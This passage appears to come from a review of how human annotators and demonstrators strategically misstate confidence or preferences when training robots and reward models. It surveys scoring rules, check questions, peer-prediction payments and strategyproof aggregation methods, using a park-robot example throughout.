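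Whether demonstrators gain by stating more confidence also depends on how the robot uses β. When the robot estimates the size of a reward gap, a higher β shrinks its estimate, so someone who judges only noise and wants noise to matter more gains by stating less confidence, like the modest courier. If the robot uses the reports as soft labels, the same person gains by stating more confidence.

People can exaggerate through their choices even when nobody asks how confident they are. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study what happens when a developer fits one reward to the pooled choices of people who disagree. In their model, the trained system has the same average effect on people's welfare as one that answers each question by copying the choice of a randomly picked annotator. An annotator who values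 the safe route one unit more than the alternative picks it 73% of the time. If they choose as if the gap were three units, they pick it 95% of the time, which, with ten annotators, makes the system 2.2 percentage points more likely to choose the safe route. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that reporting a stronger preference always helps the person reporting it, so there is no best report. The gain is limited because an annotator who always picks the safe route still supplies only a tenth of the answers, whereas under a rule that raises β with confidence, one person can outweigh several others.

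With more than two options, people can also misreport the order of their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a result that standard training on pooled comparisons behaves like a Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose three staff rank the routes safe, fast, detour, and two rank them fast, safe, detour. The safe route wins by 8 points to 7. If the two falsely rank the detour above the safe route, the safe route drops to 6 points and the fast route wins with 7.

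### Influence, pay, status and clarity

A demonstrator who wants to steer the robot will mostly exaggerate their confidence on questions where others disagree, while one who wants to keep a job has a reason to exaggerate it on every question if the employer prefers annotators who sound sure. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, cite evidence that many workers on Amazon's crowdwork platform lie about their experience or background to get better-paid tasks. They also mention "wet bias", in which a weather forecaster overstates the chance of rain, and attribute it to wanting to influence the platform's final forecast. So even the quick feedback that forecasters get may not keep reports honest when people gain by distorting them.

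Confidence can also raise a demonstrator's status among colleagues. The six studies in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012) found that overconfident people gained higher status in both new and long-lasting groups. The motive to overstate confidence should be strongest when colleagues can hear the demonstrator report it.

Colleagues who hear an exaggerated report may become more confident themselves. In *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence* (Cheng, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), people who saw an overconfident peer became more inclined to overrate their own rank. The effect lasted for days and spread to third parties, but only between members of the same group. Participants did not report being aware of it, so demonstrators influenced this way would believe their inflated reports. Collecting confidence reports in private would avoid this spread and weaken demonstrators'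 motive to impress their colleagues.

A teacher may exaggerate to be clear. The shopkeeper might feel 75% sure that the paved path is better but say "definitely", for fear that a hedged answer would confuse the robot. The shopkeeper and the robot share a goal here, and ordinary recalibration can correct the exaggeration if the shopkeeper always exaggerates to the same degree, but it can't correct for someone who exaggerates only when doing so benefits them.

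### Advisers competing for a client

Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, observed people adjusting the confidence they stated to gain influence. A client had to find a coin in a black or a white urn, with help from two advisers. In each round, the client first chose which adviser to follow. The advisers then saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second, and the proportion of black squares gave the probability that the coin was in the black urn. Each adviser answered on a ten-level scale from certainly black to certainly white. In the main experiments, about 120 people played one adviser while algorithms played the rival and the client.

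Participants claimed much more confidence than the grid justified (1.56 standard deviations). Some of this excess may have been honest, since they saw the grid so briefly. But the same people exaggerated more when the client had ignored them than when the client had chosen them, which is a clearer sign of strategy. This effect was small (0.28 standard deviations), and about a third of participants showed the opposite pattern. Advisers claimed the most confidence when they had recently done better than the rival and the client still chose the rival. The same pattern appeared when people played all three roles.

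Only the online participants earned a bonus for being chosen, so money was not the only motive. Participants exaggerated their confidence even though the client saw the outcomes and took past accuracy into account. If demonstrators behave the same way, they may state more confidence when they can see that a robot is discounting them.

Zaatri, Aderka and Hertz (2022), in *Blend in or stand out*, repeated the game online with 65 people who were paid a flat fee. Participants again gave less confident advice when the client chose them, and socially anxious participants adjusted their confidence less. When demonstrators compete for influence, weighting by stated confidence may therefore favour people who are comfortable with self-promotion.

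### Paying for honest confidence

A proper scoring rule is a payment that is highest, on average, when people state the probability they believe. The quadratic rule pays a person who states confidence q

1 − (1 − q)² if they are right, and 1 − q² if they are wrong.

If they believe that they are right with probability p, their expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²).

If the top payment is 1, the slope of the expected payment with respect to the reported confidence q is 2(p − q), where p is the demonstrator's actual confidence. The expected payment rises until q = p and then falls, so the best report is q = p. Any other report lowers the expected payment by (q − p)². With a top payment of €10, a shopkeeper who feels 70% sure expects €7.90 for reporting 70% and about €7.28 for reporting 95%.

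Suppose each extra percentage point of stated confidence gives the shopkeeper influence worth five cents. The best report is then 95%, where the extra 25 points bring €1.25 of influence against the 62-cent penalty. Larger payments reduce the exaggeration but never fully remove it.

To apply the rule, someone must also be able to check whether the person was right. They can check a claim about when the park gate closes, but no later event will show whether the shopkeeper was right to prefer flowers to speed.

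Even when the outcome can be checked, people may not respond as the theory predicts. The quadratic rule assumes that they care only about the average payment, but cautious people can reduce their risk by reporting confidence closer to 50%. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* addresses this by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the prize will want the highest chance of winning it, whatever their attitude to risk.

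Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022) that the rule fails in practice. In their earlier working paper, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), more than 40% of reports were false when participants had full information about the incentives, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Participants were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the numbers. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed that false reports tended towards the middle of the scale.

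The quadratic rule suggests why people are tempted to report confidence closer to 50%. For someone who is 70% sure, saying "60%" lowers the payment for being right from 0.91 to 0.84 but raises the payment for being wrong from 0.51 to 0.64. The increase is larger than the decrease, and people can easily overlook that it is also less likely to apply. Saying "60%" lowers the average payment by only 0.01. If a robot paid for confidence reports in this way, the payment could therefore pull reports towards 50% while demonstrators' wish for influence pushed them towards 100%.

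### Questions with known answers

Employers often check annotators by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that such questions need nearly certain answers and must look like the other questions. They model an annotator's effort as a coefficient between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward gap, so effort plays the role of β. For their test questions, they picked the comparisons that an existing reward model predicted with the highest confidence.

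In a test with 90 online annotators, some check questions were obvious, such as "Please select the first option", and others were disguised as ordinary questions. Annotators who answered all the check questions correctly also did better on the ordinary questions, and the difference was larger with the disguised checks. This shows that disguised checks are better at identifying careful annotators. It doesn't show that they expose exaggerated confidence, and they are poorly suited to that because they were selected with a reward model as questions most people agree on. When an answer is nearly certain, "100% sure" is an accurate report, so someone who says it about everything will pass. Catching that person requires hard questions with known answers, such as difficult routes in a task whose reward is known. Annotators with unusual tastes may also fail the disguised checks.

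*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a check for ordinary chatbot users, who are not under contract. The developer shows users pairs of answers, one from each of two models, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer answers from the model known to be better. The weaker model will sometimes give the better answer, so a single choice provides little evidence about the user.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many labels an employer would have to check when the correct answers aren't known. On three of four preference datasets, so many comparisons were close that even an ideal expert would have to inspect about 100 to 500 of an annotator's labels to judge reliably whether the annotator was fully attentive. The researchers suggest showing some questions twice and paying annotators for consistency. In their model, if annotators never change their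 minds, a fully attentive one always repeats their answer, and one who guesses on a fifth of the questions repeats it 90% of the time.

Extra checks help an employer less when annotators earn a bonus for passing a threshold than when their pay rises steadily with measured quality. Under a threshold bonus, an annotator can ease off until they only just expect to pass, and more checks make that point easier to judge. Steadily rising pay leaves no such point. With four times as many checks, the employer's loss from imperfect monitoring falls to about a quarter of its original size under steadily rising pay, but only to about 44% under a threshold bonus. Both schemes reward effort, but neither gives an attentive annotator a reason to be honest about a close call.

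### Payment for agreeing with others

If nobody knows the right answer, an employer can pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's. In the simplest version, the employer pays for a match. Among the ten staff, someone who prefers the fast route would match a randomly chosen colleague 22% of the time by answering honestly and 78% of the time by pretending to prefer the safe route. Anyone who knows their taste is unusual therefore has a reason to hide it.

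*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses more careful schemes, including Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, as possible ways to collect feedback for AI training. Under Prelec's method, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they are rewarded for answers that are more common than people predicted. If the staff expect 20% to choose the fast route and 30% do, those who chose it earn a bonus even though they are in the minority. The method's guarantee of honesty requires a large group whose members treat their own opinions as evidence about other people's. Like a scoring rule, the method can also fail if people value influence over the robot more than the payment.

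### Limits on how much confidence people can claim

A fixed budget prevents people from claiming certainty about everything. The robot might give each person 100 points to divide among ten questions and weight each answer by its points. However, a strategic person will put points where they can change a result that person cares about. The shopkeeper may be surest that the robot should avoid a locked gate, but if everyone agrees about the gate, putting points on it won't change the result. If each point has the same effect, the best plan is to put all 100 on one question. Deducting the square of each answer's weight from the budget encourages people to set weights in proportion to what is at stake, but the weights still measure stakes and not reliability. A budget also gives a veteran and a beginner the same total influence, which removes differences in β that the robot could have used.

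A stricter approach ignores how strong people's preferences are. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody gains by lying if the robot decides each question by a weighted majority vote, with weights fixed before it hears any reports. The weights therefore cannot depend on stated confidence. But in the earlier example, where seven staff mildly prefer the fast route and three strongly prefer the safe one, a majority vote chooses the fast route no matter how much the three care, so the possible loss has no limit.

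Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a version that, in effect, lets a randomly chosen person decide each question. The loss was limited in the data they examined on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. None of the datasets contained a small group with very strong preferences opposed by a nearly indifferent majority.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a training method strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. They prove that with k annotators, any such method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average reward, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. But a method that ignores misreporting can do worse. In a case they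 construct for one existing method, a single annotator makes the result almost worthless by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

Their own method estimates each person's reward separately and takes the median for each feature, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose five staff think that a metre of flower bed is worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 minutes of delay. If the last one claims 50 instead, the average rises from 3 to 12 but the median stays at 3. The method leaves only a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each person answers more questions. Its results approach the best possible as the numbers of people and answers grow. These guarantees require that the robot can adjust every feature independently, which it can't do in the park because avoiding flowers takes longer.

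Hao and Duan criticise the median because it never gives full credit to the most accurate person, however long that person's record. They study workers who report traffic conditions to a navigation company, which later learns the truth from road sensors. Their method adjusts each worker's weight according to past accuracy, so it works like a scoring rule whose reward is future influence. They prove that workers then do best by reporting honestly. When the number of rounds increases a hundredfold, the total shortfall compared with the best worker grows about tenfold, whereas under the median it can grow a hundredfold. The method needs sensors or some other way to check reports against the truth, and preferences have no such check. Future influence is also a weak reward for an annotator who is about to leave.

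### Whether confidence helps when everyone is honest

Protecting confidence reports from manipulation is worthwhile only if honest reports are useful. Li and Varshney (2017), in *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?*, conclude that they are not, at least when workers can skip questions. In their model, several workers answer yes-or-no questions that together classify an object. All the workers skip questions they are unsure about, know how likely their other answers are to be right, and report this likelihood honestly in a few broad bands.

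If μ is the average accuracy of the answers people choose to give, the weight they derive for a worker who answers n questions is

μ⁻ⁿ.

At μ = 0.8, a worker who answers three questions has a weight of 1.95, and a worker who answers one has 1.25. The weight formula does not include stated confidence. Li and Varshney used stated confidence only as one way to estimate μ, and known-answer questions gave better estimates overall in their simulations. With four confidence bands, the estimate from stated confidence could not exceed 0.875, the midpoint of the top band.

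This conclusion is limited because the derivation assigns every answer the crowd's average accuracy, whatever confidence band the worker reported, so confidence could not affect the weights. Even coarse confidence reports can help if they are honest and accurate. Suppose three honest workers answer one question, and their reported bands have midpoints of 87.5%, 62.5% and 62.5%. If those midpoints match the workers' actual accuracy, a majority vote is right 80% of the time. Log-odds weighting gives the workers weights of 1.95, 0.51 and 0.51, so the robot follows the first worker and is right 87.5% of the time.

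Skipping a question is a crude way to report low confidence, and people can manipulate it. A worker's weight rises with the number of questions they answer, so someone who guesses at every question gets the highest weight.

*Design and Evaluation of Crowdsourcing Platforms Based on Users' Confidence Judgments* (Nili Ahmadabadi, Haghifam and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that selects people by how well their confidence tracks their accuracy, then weights their votes by confidence. The system made fewer errors than a conventional one in simulations of certain groups and in an experiment where people guessed the gender of tweet writers. The researchers propose measuring how well confidence tracks accuracy only when people enrol, and relying on that result for later tasks. That would leave later confidence reports open to exaggeration.
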